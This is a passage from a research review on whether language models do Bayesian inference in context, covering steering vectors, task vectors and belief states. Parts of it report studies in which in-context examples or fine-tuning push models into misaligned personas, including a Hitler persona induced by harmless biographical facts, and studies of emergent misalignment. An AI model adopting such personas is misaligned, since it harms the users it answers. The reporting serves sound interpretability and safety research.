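Two forecasters can agree on a probability but have different amounts of evidence for it. The Bayesian forecast for a coin landing heads is 0.5 both after one head in two flips and after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. Li and colleagues distinguish between a belief's *content*, which is the current forecast, and its *weight*, which is the number of new observations the forecast is worth.

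The difference also matters for the ruthless character. In the invented example earlier in this report, the probability of another ruthless answer is 0.79 after six ruthless answers and 0.80 after 20, so a test of the next answer would hardly distinguish the two prompts. But after six ruthless answers, it would take three ordinary ones to make the ordinary assistant the more probable source again, and after 20 it would take 17.

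To measure weight, Li and colleagues added m new flips to a prompt and calculated how strongly the resulting forecast depended on the proportion of heads in the old evidence (a) and in the new (S). Then

weight = m × a / S

For a Bayesian who has seen 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, which gives the correct weight of 64.

The researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed 64 coin flips, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. A Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from both. Judging by their stated estimates, the models gave the list as much weight as a Bayesian would give 20 to 53 flips, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In five of the six models run locally, even when a list and a summary led to the same estimate, the estimates differed after the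 same 16 new flips were added.

A list of 64 flips with 75% heads has the same proportion of heads as a list of eight such flips repeated eight times, so these experiments also bear on repeated examples. The weight a Bayesian gives the flips should rise eightfold between eight flips and 64. Judging by the probability each model gave for the next flip, the weight rose from 2.5 to 21 in Qwen3.8-27B, so it grew at the right rate but started too low. It stayed between 3 and 7 at every length in Qwen3-8B, and hardly grew beyond 32 flips in Llama-3.1-8B. Coin flips can't show whether a model would detect an accidental duplicate, because two separate heads look the same as one head written twice.

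#### What this means for point estimates

A point estimate records a best guess but not how much evidence supports it. If a model compressed its examples into a point estimate and then ignored them, it would respond to new evidence in the same way after 8 flips as after 64. Qwen3-8B comes close to this pattern, while Qwen3.8-27B clearly doesn't. Comparing a task vector with real examples on the next answer can't show whether the amount of evidence was kept, even if the comparison includes the full output probabilities, because two states can give the same forecast and still respond differently to new evidence.

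Li and colleagues also tried to transfer weight directly. They subtracted the average activations for lists of 8 flips from those for lists of 64 and added the difference to the activations for a short list. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short list was then worth 3 to 5 flips, compared with 17 for a real list of 64. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was worth 2 to 3, compared with 21. Copying the activations from the last few positions of a long list didn't transfer the weight either.

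One proposal is that some language models keep no count of their evidence and instead estimate its weight each time from the text they can still attend to. In one test, the positions after a list of 64 flips were blocked from attending to the first 48. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 34% of the list's effect on the forecast and 29% of its weight, although the last 16 flips could still attend to the earlier ones.

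This does not necessarily conflict with a result from Chlon and colleagues, whose probes recovered the numbers of heads and flips almost perfectly from the activations. A token's position already reveals how many flips came before it, and a model may contain a number without using it to weigh new evidence. Chlon and colleagues did show that patching related activations changes the next forecast, which is evidence about content.

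Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether the prompt listed or summarised them. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both lists and summaries the weight of about 64 flips, though Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave a list.

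New evidence often quickly removed the effect of vectors added without supporting text. Li and colleagues added a vector for "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" once, at the end of a list. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector changed the forecast about as much as real flips would. Sixteen new flips then removed most of the effect, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, where most layers carry a running state forward instead of using full attention, the effect lasted at least as long as that of real flips. If personas behave as coins did in the two smaller models, a vector could reproduce the ruthless character's answers to new questions, but it could take far fewer kind answers to undo its effect than to undo that of the original examples.

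## Whether examples and steering vectors shift the same belief

In those coin experiments, Li and colleagues added the vector only once, but steering usually adds it at every position while the model reads and answers. Bigelow and colleagues, who ran the ruthless-character test, propose that this kind of steering and the examples in a prompt both change the log odds the model gives to a persona. On their account, examples supply evidence and a steering vector changes the prior.

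### One equation for both

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after the examples are the log prior odds, b, plus the log likelihood ratio. Every answer in the prompt is one the character would give, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that each of the N answers leaves the character's likelihood unchanged and shrinks the alternative's by a constant factor. The log likelihood ratio would then be γN, for some constant γ. But earlier research had found that language models gain less from each further example, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply γN by N^(−α), which gives γN^(1−α).

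For steering, they assume the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, nearly at right angles to each other, and that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds of a concept. Adding the direction with strength m then adds the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Together:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The model switches when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

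N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at (4 − 2m)² examples, which is 16 without steering (m = 0), 4 at m = 1 and 36 at m = −1. The table gives the probability of the character.

| Examples | m = −1 | No steering | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
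| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

A unit of steering always adds 2 to the log odds, but the number of examples it replaces varies because later examples add less. Steering towards the character reduces the number of examples needed by 12, while steering away from it increases the number by 20.

### How well the equation predicts

Bigelow and colleagues made a difference-of-means vector for each of their five personas by contrasting in-character with out-of-character answers. Both sets of answers contained equal numbers of Yes and No, so the vector couldn't simply represent one of those words. They added the vector at the layer where it worked best (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B).

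For each persona, they averaged the model's probability of an in-character answer at every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to these 725 averages. To test the equation, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between predictions and results was 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and actual switching points was 0.97.

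The results were similar in other models. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98. The equation also worked for a task without a persona, learning permuted labels for financial news (0.96). It worked less well for traits that a model readily shows, such as an interest in science (0.87).

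Bigelow and colleagues also found that the equation holds only for moderate steering, between strengths of about −3 and 3 for the three "dark" personality traits and −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of moral nihilism. With stronger steering, the probability of an in-character answer returned towards 0.5, even after many examples, whereas the equation predicts near certainty. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The model may represent the personas non-linearly or hardly at all, or the method may have produced poor vectors.

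Bigelow and colleagues also recomputed the steering vectors from questions that followed other examples, expecting a stronger signal. When all the vectors were scaled to the same length, the new ones had a weaker effect than the original. Their direction also changed abruptly once the prompt contained one example. If the contrast between in-character and out-of-character answers changes direction once there is any context, a fixed direction can at best approximate the persona.

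### From a good fit to Bayes' rule

A system could obey the same equation and produce the same S-shaped (logistic) curve without comparing hypotheses. If examples and steering both push the residual stream along one direction, their effects add up because the stream is a sum, and softmax turns the total into that curve.

High correlations can't distinguish such similar possibilities. For example, a suitably scaled cumulative normal curve never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point. The held-out test was also fairly easy, because the strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart and most predictions therefore interpolated between nearby known results. A harder test would fit b, γ and α to results from unsteered prompts and a to results from steering without examples, then predict the results for every combination of examples and steering.

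With only four parameters fitted to 725 averages, overfitting is unlikely. But nothing requires the fitted values to match the probabilities they are supposed to represent. In the worked case, the log odds start at −4, so the unprompted model gives an in-character answer with a probability of 0.018. If the character always gives that answer, it is at least 55 times as likely as the default assistant to do so, and by Bayes' rule each such answer should add at least 4 to the log odds. In the equation, the first example adds 1 and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. Exact updating on independent answers could delay the switch until the sixteenth example only if the prior odds were around 1 to 10²⁸.

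Those numbers are invented, but the same problem arises for any model that almost never answers in character at first and still needs many examples to switch. Llama-3.1-70B switches after a few examples, so its behaviour looks closer to exact Bayesian inference. The slower switch in smaller models is consistent with Imran and colleagues' finding that models change their probabilities too little.

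The discount α also departs from exact Bayesian updating, in which α should be zero for independent evidence. With α = 0.5, 16 examples count as 4 and 64 count as 8. Some discount would be justified if many of the examples were near-repeats, but it should then be smaller for a varied set than for a repetitive one. Bigelow and colleagues based the form of the discount on the observed behaviour of language models, so their equation describes how models depart from exact updating but doesn't explain why.

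The equation also fits averages better than single prompts. If the model switched abruptly on every prompt, but at different points, such as after 5 examples on one and 40 on another, the average would still rise smoothly. The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that belief in the character grows gradually within any one prompt.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the equation to a task with no personas. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a grid or a ring, gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of words generated by a random walk between neighbours, and had it name a possible next word. Here b depends on the number of bits needed to describe the arrangement, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted prior was lower for the grid. They interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, and say copying couldn't produce such a preference.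 But with only two arrangements, any difference that happened to favour the ring would look like a preference for simplicity.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of walk and found that the model took longer to learn the grid when more of the text came from the ring. They argue that copying can't explain this, but a prompt with more ring text also contains fewer grid steps to copy. Their evidence from activations is better. When half the text came from each arrangement, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate sets of directions. Adding a grid-minus-ring vector to the activations on ring prompts reproduced 45% of the difference between the two, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies in parallel, although the belief equation fitted its behaviour well.

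### Whether steering changes the prior

In the equation, neither a·m nor b depends on the examples, so the predictions are the same whether steering changes the prior or adds a fixed amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because its effect is the same for every input.

Coin flips can distinguish a change of prior from other constant shifts. Suppose steering gave a model a prior equivalent to having seen 10 heads and 2 tails, so that it forecast heads with probability 0.83. After 16 real heads and 16 real tails, the forecast should fall to 26/44, or 0.59, because evidence gradually outweighs any such prior. A vector that only pushed the model towards saying "heads" would keep the forecast at 0.83.

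Li and colleagues kept a vector for "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" applied at every position as they added new flips. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector's effect on the log odds of heads stayed constant as the flips accumulated. This fits the form of Bigelow's equation, but the vector seems to shift the answer directly rather than act as a prior about the coin. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect grew with the number of new flips. In Qwen3-8B, the vector did not change the forecast until new flips arrived, and it made the model respond much less to them. Neither Qwen model fit the equation, and none of the three models treated the vector as a Bayesian would treat a new prior about a coin.

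A persona test could still give a different result, because its two hypotheses are characters, and changing the prior odds between them does add a constant to the log odds. But the claim that steering changes the prior can't be true in general if it is false for a coin.

Baker and colleagues (July 2026) steer a model without adding a vector, by choosing prompts according to how they change the posterior. Their method samples possible sources from a small transformer's output, calculates how a prompt would change the probability of each source, and looks for a prompt that makes a chosen kind of continuation likely. It never runs the transformer during the search. With prompts of six symbols, it often found one of the best prompts. With 50 symbols, the results were mixed, and on one task it did far worse than a method that searches using the transformer itself.

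When the method works, it is stronger evidence for inference than a fitted curve, because it predicts a prompt's effect from the prior and the likelihoods alone. But it depends on knowing what form the sources take, and Baker and colleagues write that real-world transformers match the assumption "at best loosely".

### Beliefs about a story

Two hypotheses are enough to test whether a character is answering, but stories involve many overlapping concepts, and the evidence can change direction. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short synthetic stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model rated the story so far from 0 to 10 for six emotions, such as happiness and sadness, or for six genres. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped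 further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

They then ran the same stories without asking for ratings and trained linear probes on the activations to predict the ratings. The probes' typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both emotions and genres, so the model had represented a story's mood even without being asked about it.

The researchers reduced the ratings and activations to a few dimensions each and measured the distances between concepts. Concepts with similar ratings also tended to be close together in the activations, and the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. The distances between emotions also closely matched those in human judgements of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. However, six concepts give only 15 distances. A set of six arbitrary concepts also had a correlation of 0.71, so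 some of the agreement must come from something other than the natural structure of emotions.

Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering towards one emotion generally had more effect on others that were close to it (a correlation of 0.65 with distance). Vectors taken from the probes had little effect when added at a single layer, because later layers corrected for them, and worked only when added across seven layers. Difference-of-means vectors worked at one layer and affected other emotions less, but their largest effects were smaller.

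This spillover conflicts with the assumption behind the belief equation that different concepts have nearly independent directions, but it may still be consistent with Bayesian inference. If sad stories are often also angry, a reader who becomes more confident that a story is sad should also expect more anger. The network may store that expectation as overlap between the two directions.

It is harder to justify calling the ratings beliefs. A rating of 5 for happiness could mean that the model is sure the story is moderately happy, or that it can't tell whether the story is very happy or not happy at all. Averaging the possible ratings gives a position on the scale but hides this difference, which a posterior would preserve. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues also say that they can't easily model the updates directly, because the amount of evidence varies widely from sentence to sentence. Their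 results give good evidence that a story moves the model through an organised space of concepts, but much less evidence that the model moves by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

### Traits the examples never showed

In the ruthless-character test, a model is asked for more answers of the kind it has just seen. A change in traits that the examples don't mention would be stronger evidence that context changes a model's belief about who is speaking. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with first-person answers containing facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. Each fact was harmless and expressed no political or moral opinion.

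Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts and nearly always after 15. The belief equation fitted this rise well. Another model scored the answers to five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, from 0 for misaligned to 100 for aligned. The average fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from 91 to 74, partly because many of them had little to do with the persona. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as often, but its answers changed much less.

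Inference about a character explains this result easily, because the facts identify a person whose opinions are covered at length in the model's training data. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this is because the lists don't point to any coherent, well-known character.

A model can, however, identify a character without answering as that character. In reply to a comment on their post, Berczi and colleagues call the effect "largely role-play", because the models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona. The commenter had tried similar prompts on the same Llama model and found that it sometimes described the person behind the answers without speaking as him. The latent-inference account predicts that a model will work out whom the facts describe. Whether it then answers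 as that person depends on a separate inference about what the user wants.

*Overlapping directions* offer another explanation. If the direction for this historical figure partly overlaps the direction for cruelty, anything that moves the activations towards one also moves them towards the other. Most of the evidence for this comes from training rather than prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data acted through a small set of directions the model already had. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. These directions resemble the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

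The two explanations differ most for characters with unusual combinations of traits. A well-known fictional surgeon, for example, might be cruel to colleagues but very patient with children. A model that infers the character from a few facts about her career should reproduce both traits. If overlap between directions explains the whole effect, some cruelty should also appear in the way she talks to children, because cruelty and impatience usually go together.

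*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) comes close to this test by comparing whole profiles of traits. The researchers gave a model lines spoken by 256 fictional characters, with almost no words that name a trait, and measured its activations along 385 trait directions. The profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the characters' personality ratings, or 0.40 on the 195 better-defined traits. The model therefore picks up far more than how good or evil a character is. Some of this may come from memory, though, since a model that recognises a line from *The Godfather* can draw on what it learned about Michael Corleone in training.

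In another experiment by Berczi and colleagues, the prompt mixed facts about Hitler with answers typical of an AI, and formatting tags marked one of the two sets. The model adopted the Hitler persona when the new question was formatted like the Hitler facts, and stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it wasn't. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. A vector that added the same amount to every answer couldn't produce this pattern. Bayesian inference can explain it if the model treats the tag as evidence of who is answering, but so can a copying head that attends to examples with matching tags.

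Answers typical of an AI could also partly undo a persona that fine-tuning had given GPT-4.1. They recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five. This fits adding log odds, with longer training making the prior harder to overcome. Yet after one or two passes, the first four to eight of these answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, even though their content was evidence against that persona. Berczi and colleagues think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data.

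Results from fine-tuning may not carry over to prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on insecure code or harmful advice and then tested them on 822 other prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's activation space, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The directions for misalignment also depended on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

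When Li, Dai and colleagues prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, its answers were equally evil at every distance. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil character. Their result also suggests that a prompted character affects answers on every subject, as inference about a speaker would predict, while the effects of training spread mainly to similar prompts. But their prompts elicited the persona directly, and a list of harmless facts might produce either pattern.

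## Whether copying heads and task vectors can compute a posterior

Copying and Bayesian inference can give very similar forecasts. Suppose a text uses only the tokens A, B and C, and the tokens after the first three As are B, B and C. At the fourth A, a head that copies in proportion to what it finds gives B a probability of 2/3, C 1/3 and A zero. A Bayesian might begin by treating every possible set of next-token probabilities as equally likely (a uniform *Dirichlet prior*). Bayes' rule then adds one to each count:

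probability of B after A = (2 + 1) / (3 + 3) = 1/2

C gets 1/3 and A gets 1/6. This extends the coin formula to three outcomes. As with coins, the two forecasts differ noticeably only when there is little evidence.

An attention head could easily close this gap. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to each of the three matches and a weight of 3 to a fixed position, such as the first token, which contributes an equal mixture of A, B and C. B then gets 2 from the matches and 1 from the fixed position, out of a total of 6, so its probability is 1/2. After 300 matches the fixed position has little effect, as should be true of a prior after that much evidence. The head's output equals the Bayesian's average over all hypotheses about where the text came from, even though no part of the head represents any of them.

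### Learning to count

Training can produce copying heads that come close to computing a posterior. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence used a new, randomly drawn table of these probabilities for two or three tokens, so the network had to estimate the table from the sequence. Two-layer networks came close to the lowest loss Bayesian inference could achieve. Their attention patterns matched the induction circuit, except that the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token and combined them into a statistic.

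The networks learned in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then used each token's overall frequency in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quite suddenly to how often each token had followed the current one. Edelman and colleagues treat both kinds of counting as Bayesian strategies. Counting overall frequencies would be correct if the tokens were independent, but the tokens in these sequences are not. A network can therefore update sensibly within a poor set of hypotheses. The networks learned the correct strategy faster when the researchers changed the training data so that overall frequencies were useless.

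A loss close to the Bayesian's doesn't prove that the networks add one to each count. The circuit that Edelman and colleagues construct by hand produces raw counts, and adding one makes very little difference in a long sequence. Changing the prior would be a more sensitive test. If most chains had a highly predictable next token, a Bayesian would add less to each count, perhaps 0.1, and would give B a probability of 0.64 in the example above. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman's team assumed unlimited training data and did not explore how well the networks perform when the prior changes.

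### What attention weights stand for

In the example with A, B and C, the head's output is Bayesian, but its attention weights are not posterior probabilities, even though they sum to one. The head puts 1/6 of its attention on each match and 1/2 on the fixed position, and neither number is the probability of a hypothesis about the table.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives conditions under which softmax attention weights are exactly posterior probabilities. The hypotheses must be about which earlier position is the source of the information the head needs. The query must be a noisy copy of that position's key, with Gaussian noise whose variance is the square root of the key's dimension. The prior must also cancel a term that depends on each key's length, which happens if all keys have the same length and all positions are equally probable beforehand,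 or if longer keys have a suitably higher prior.

A suitable prior exists for any set of keys, so this equality can't show that training taught a head to infer anything. Its hypotheses are also the wrong ones for explaining mode switching. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the ruthless character's answer about the lost wallet, that answer may well be the most relevant one, but the model doesn't necessarily give the ruthless character a probability of 0.9.

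Chedid also separates how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis from how much the hypothesis affects the forecast. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 and gives a token a probability of 0, while the other gives it 0.8, the token's probability is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, all of it from the unlikely hypothesis. If the two hypotheses give the token 0.70 and 0.69, their relative probabilities hardly affect the forecast. A model's forecasts therefore reveal its beliefs about the hypotheses only where the hypotheses' predictions differ.

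### Small networks with known posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested transformers on tasks for which they could calculate the posterior exactly. In one task, each sequence matches 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs, in a new random arrangement, and reveals the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a probability of 1/4, so the correct forecast has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2 bits. The entropy of a 2.7-million-parameter transformer's forecasts differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. The transformer couldn't have memorised the arrangements, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

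Another task generated each sequence from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose smoothly to 0.029 bits at 50 observations. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, so the precision evidently depends on the details of training.

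Neither task required much choice between sources. In the matching task, a network can compute the exact posterior by giving equal probability to every output it hasn't seen yet, without evaluating any complete arrangement. In the hidden Markov task, each sequence starts with a header that encodes the Markov model's probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit their claim to elimination and step-by-step tracking. In the ruthless-character test, by contrast, the language model has to identify a source that nobody has described to it.

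The experiments show how a network can divide the computation among its parts. In the matching task, one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. That layer's keys for different inputs were nearly at right angles, so later layers could look up one item without much interference from the rest. In deeper layers, attention narrowed to the possibilities that remained. Late in training, the attention patterns hardly changed, but the vectors the heads produced spread out along a curve ordered by the remaining uncertainty, and predictions near the end of each sequence improved. Probes suggested that attention mostly moved information while the feed-forward blocks did most of the numerical updating.

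Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer performs its own step of the calculation, but removing a layer from a small trained network would disrupt almost any calculation. Training a network without attention in its top two layers was more informative. Its error was 0.0016 bits on hidden Markov sequences of the trained length, but 1.79 bits on longer sequences of 50 observations. Attention in the late layers was apparently necessary for a method that also works on longer sequences.

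A model can also compute a posterior without attention. Mamba is an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. In the direct comparison on the hidden Markov task, it had about half the transformer's error.

### Mixtures of task vectors

Earlier experiments on task vectors couldn't show whether a vector represents uncertainty about the task, because nobody knew the correct posterior. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, solved this by training small transformers on tasks of their own design. In the simplest task, every sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network has to predict the next roll. The other two tasks were linear regression with three possible sets of weights and Markov chains with three possible transition tables.

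They defined a task vector θ as the average residual stream after a long sequence from one task, minus the average over all tasks. They then tested whether the stream at any point is approximately

overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the current token

where the coefficients β are never negative and add up to 1. If the network stores its posterior in this form, each coefficient should equal the posterior probability of its task.

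Suppose the three dice show a six with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each is equally likely beforehand. After one six, their posterior probabilities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the residual stream should contain 0.6 of the first task vector, 0.3 of the second and 0.1 of the third. After a second six, the coefficients should be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

In most layers, the formula accounted for nearly all the variation in the stream, and in all three tasks the coefficients closely followed the correct posterior as the sequence grew. The fit was worse in the last layers. For Markov chains, the formula explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in the last two layers, where the task and token vectors no longer combined by simple addition.

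Yan and colleagues also set the coefficients to random values and checked whether the forecasts matched the new mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from that mixture's forecast fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. In a control on the Markov chains, they kept the same plane of activation space but assigned its corners to the wrong tasks, which gave a divergence between 0.14 and 0.20. These small networks therefore use the proportions of the task vectors much as a Bayesian would use a posterior.

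Later layers still have to turn a mixture of vectors into a mixture of probabilities. If two equally probable tasks give Yes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the Bayesian forecast is their average, 0.745. Averaging the corresponding logits and then applying softmax would give 0.91 instead. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks can produce the Bayesian forecast. One looks up each task's forecast and averages the probabilities, and the other takes the logarithm of the result so that softmax recovers the averaged probabilities. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiment with changed coefficients suggests that training produces something similar.

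### Tasks the network hasn't seen

A posterior over known tasks is of little use when a sequence comes from a new one. Yan and colleagues studied this situation by training networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and up to 1,024 rare ones, which made up the rest. With few rare tasks, the networks' forecasts were closer to Bayesian inference over the training tasks, which the researchers call *task retrieval*. With many rare tasks and enough training, the forecasts were closer to an estimate from the sequence itself, which they call *extrapolative task learning*.

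The amount of data for each rare task seems to have caused the change. When the researchers kept that amount constant as they added tasks, the change did not occur within the range they could test. Making the networks wider only delayed the change. Networks apparently memorise the tasks they see often and learn a general method for the others.

Retrieval and extrapolation used different parts of activation space. In networks trained on many rare tasks, the activations for unfamiliar tasks lay almost at right angles to the task vectors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so the researchers checked that the separation developed during training. They then subtracted each set of directions from the activations. The table shows how much of the benefit of context this removed. Figures above 100% mean that the network predicted worse than with no context.

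| Task | Task-vector directions subtracted: common tasks | Task-vector directions subtracted: unfamiliar tasks | Extrapolation directions subtracted: common tasks | Extrapolation directions subtracted: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other, a pattern called a *double dissociation*. Subtracting random directions destroyed only 2 to 3% of the benefit. Yan and colleagues found the extrapolation directions by searching for ones that mattered for the rare tasks, so the damage to unfamiliar tasks is partly a product of the search. The small effect on common tasks is harder to attribute to the search.

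#### A broader prior

Extrapolation may look like the end of Bayesian inference, since the network stops choosing from a list of known sources. But the formulas that Yan and colleagues use to define it are exact Bayesian forecasts with a different prior. The prior for retrieval covers only the tasks in the training data, while the prior for extrapolation covers every task the data generator could have produced. For dice, the extrapolation forecast for a six is

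(number of sixes + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

Suppose an unfamiliar die shows 18 sixes in 20 rolls. Retrieval assigns almost all the probability to the known die that shows a six 60% of the time, so it forecasts a six with probability 0.6 however long the sequence continues. Extrapolation forecasts 19/26, or 0.73, and approaches the true probability with more rolls. For Markov chains, extrapolation uses the same add-one counting that Edelman's networks approximated, so a statistical induction head could perform it. A linear probe can read such counts from the extrapolation directions.

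Every training sequence came from a finite list of tasks, so an exact Bayesian who knew the training data would behave differently from a network that extrapolates beyond that list. In that sense the network departs from Bayesian inference, as Ujváry and colleagues argued from other experiments. The departure is useful because it lets the network handle new tasks.

A single Bayesian model could also combine both modes. Its prior could give 30% to each of the three known dice and spread the other 10% across all possible dice. After 18 sixes in 20 rolls, it would still assign about 97% probability to the known die that favours sixes, because that many sixes would be even less likely on average across all possible dice. After 90 sixes in 100 rolls, it would assign nearly all the probability to the broader set. Separate directions for the two modes are compatible with this calculation but don't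 show that a network performs it. Researchers would have to show that the network moves from retrieval to extrapolation at the rate Bayes' rule predicts from the evidence.

#### Where task vectors break down

The scheme works only if the network can summarise a long context briefly. For dice, the counts are enough, and Yan and colleagues found similar results for Markov chains in which the next token depends on up to ten earlier ones. They then used a *Dyck language*, a set of strings of correctly balanced brackets, such as "(()())". For each sequence, they chose one string of 20 brackets and scattered the brackets, in order, among random tokens. A closing bracket in these sequences may match an opening one almost any distance back.

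A task vector for each string, together with the last few brackets, no longer described the activations, and left nearly all the variation unexplained at positions that required matching a distant bracket. The number of brackets still open also left 58 to 84% of the variation unexplained. The entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network seems to have stored that sequence instead of a compact belief about the task.

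A list of answers from a stable character is like the dice, because the order of the answers hardly matters. A story is more like the brackets, because a promise in the first chapter may determine what a character does in the tenth. A fixed vector for "tragedy" or "ruthless narrator" can't record what the promise was.

### Keeping track of a changing state

The posterior over dice concerns something that stays fixed throughout a sequence. When the source is a hidden Markov model, its state can change at each step, so a reader who knows the source must still work out which state it has reached. Researchers call the probabilities of the possible states a *belief state*. With three states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

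*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). Before seeing any digits, a reader who knows this rule should give 0 and 1 equal probability of coming next. After "01", the reader should still give them equal probability, but now knows that the digit after that will be 0. The two belief states differ although the forecasts for the next digit are the same.

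Shai's team trained a small transformer on a source whose possible belief states form a fractal in a triangle. Linear regression recovered almost the same fractal from the residual stream. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared. In another network, distances between activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The team concludes that networks trained only to predict the next token also represent information about later ones.

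An exact belief update proceeds one token at a time, whereas attention processes all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this. Its attention block computes approximately

starting belief + Σ (belief given one earlier token alone − starting belief), summed over the earlier tokens

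Each token moves the point towards one corner of the triangle. The attention weights barely depend on which token is being attended to. They shrink steadily with distance because older tokens reveal less about the current state.

The sum treats every token as a separate correction, so it can't be the exact posterior. If three tokens each raised a state's probability by 0.3 from a starting value of 0.33, the total would be 1.23, but a probability can't exceed 1. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the correct one, which the feed-forward block then transformed into the correct shape. Attention therefore performed part of the inference by adding up evidence, with weights that depended on the distance between tokens rather than on belief.

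### From toy data to language

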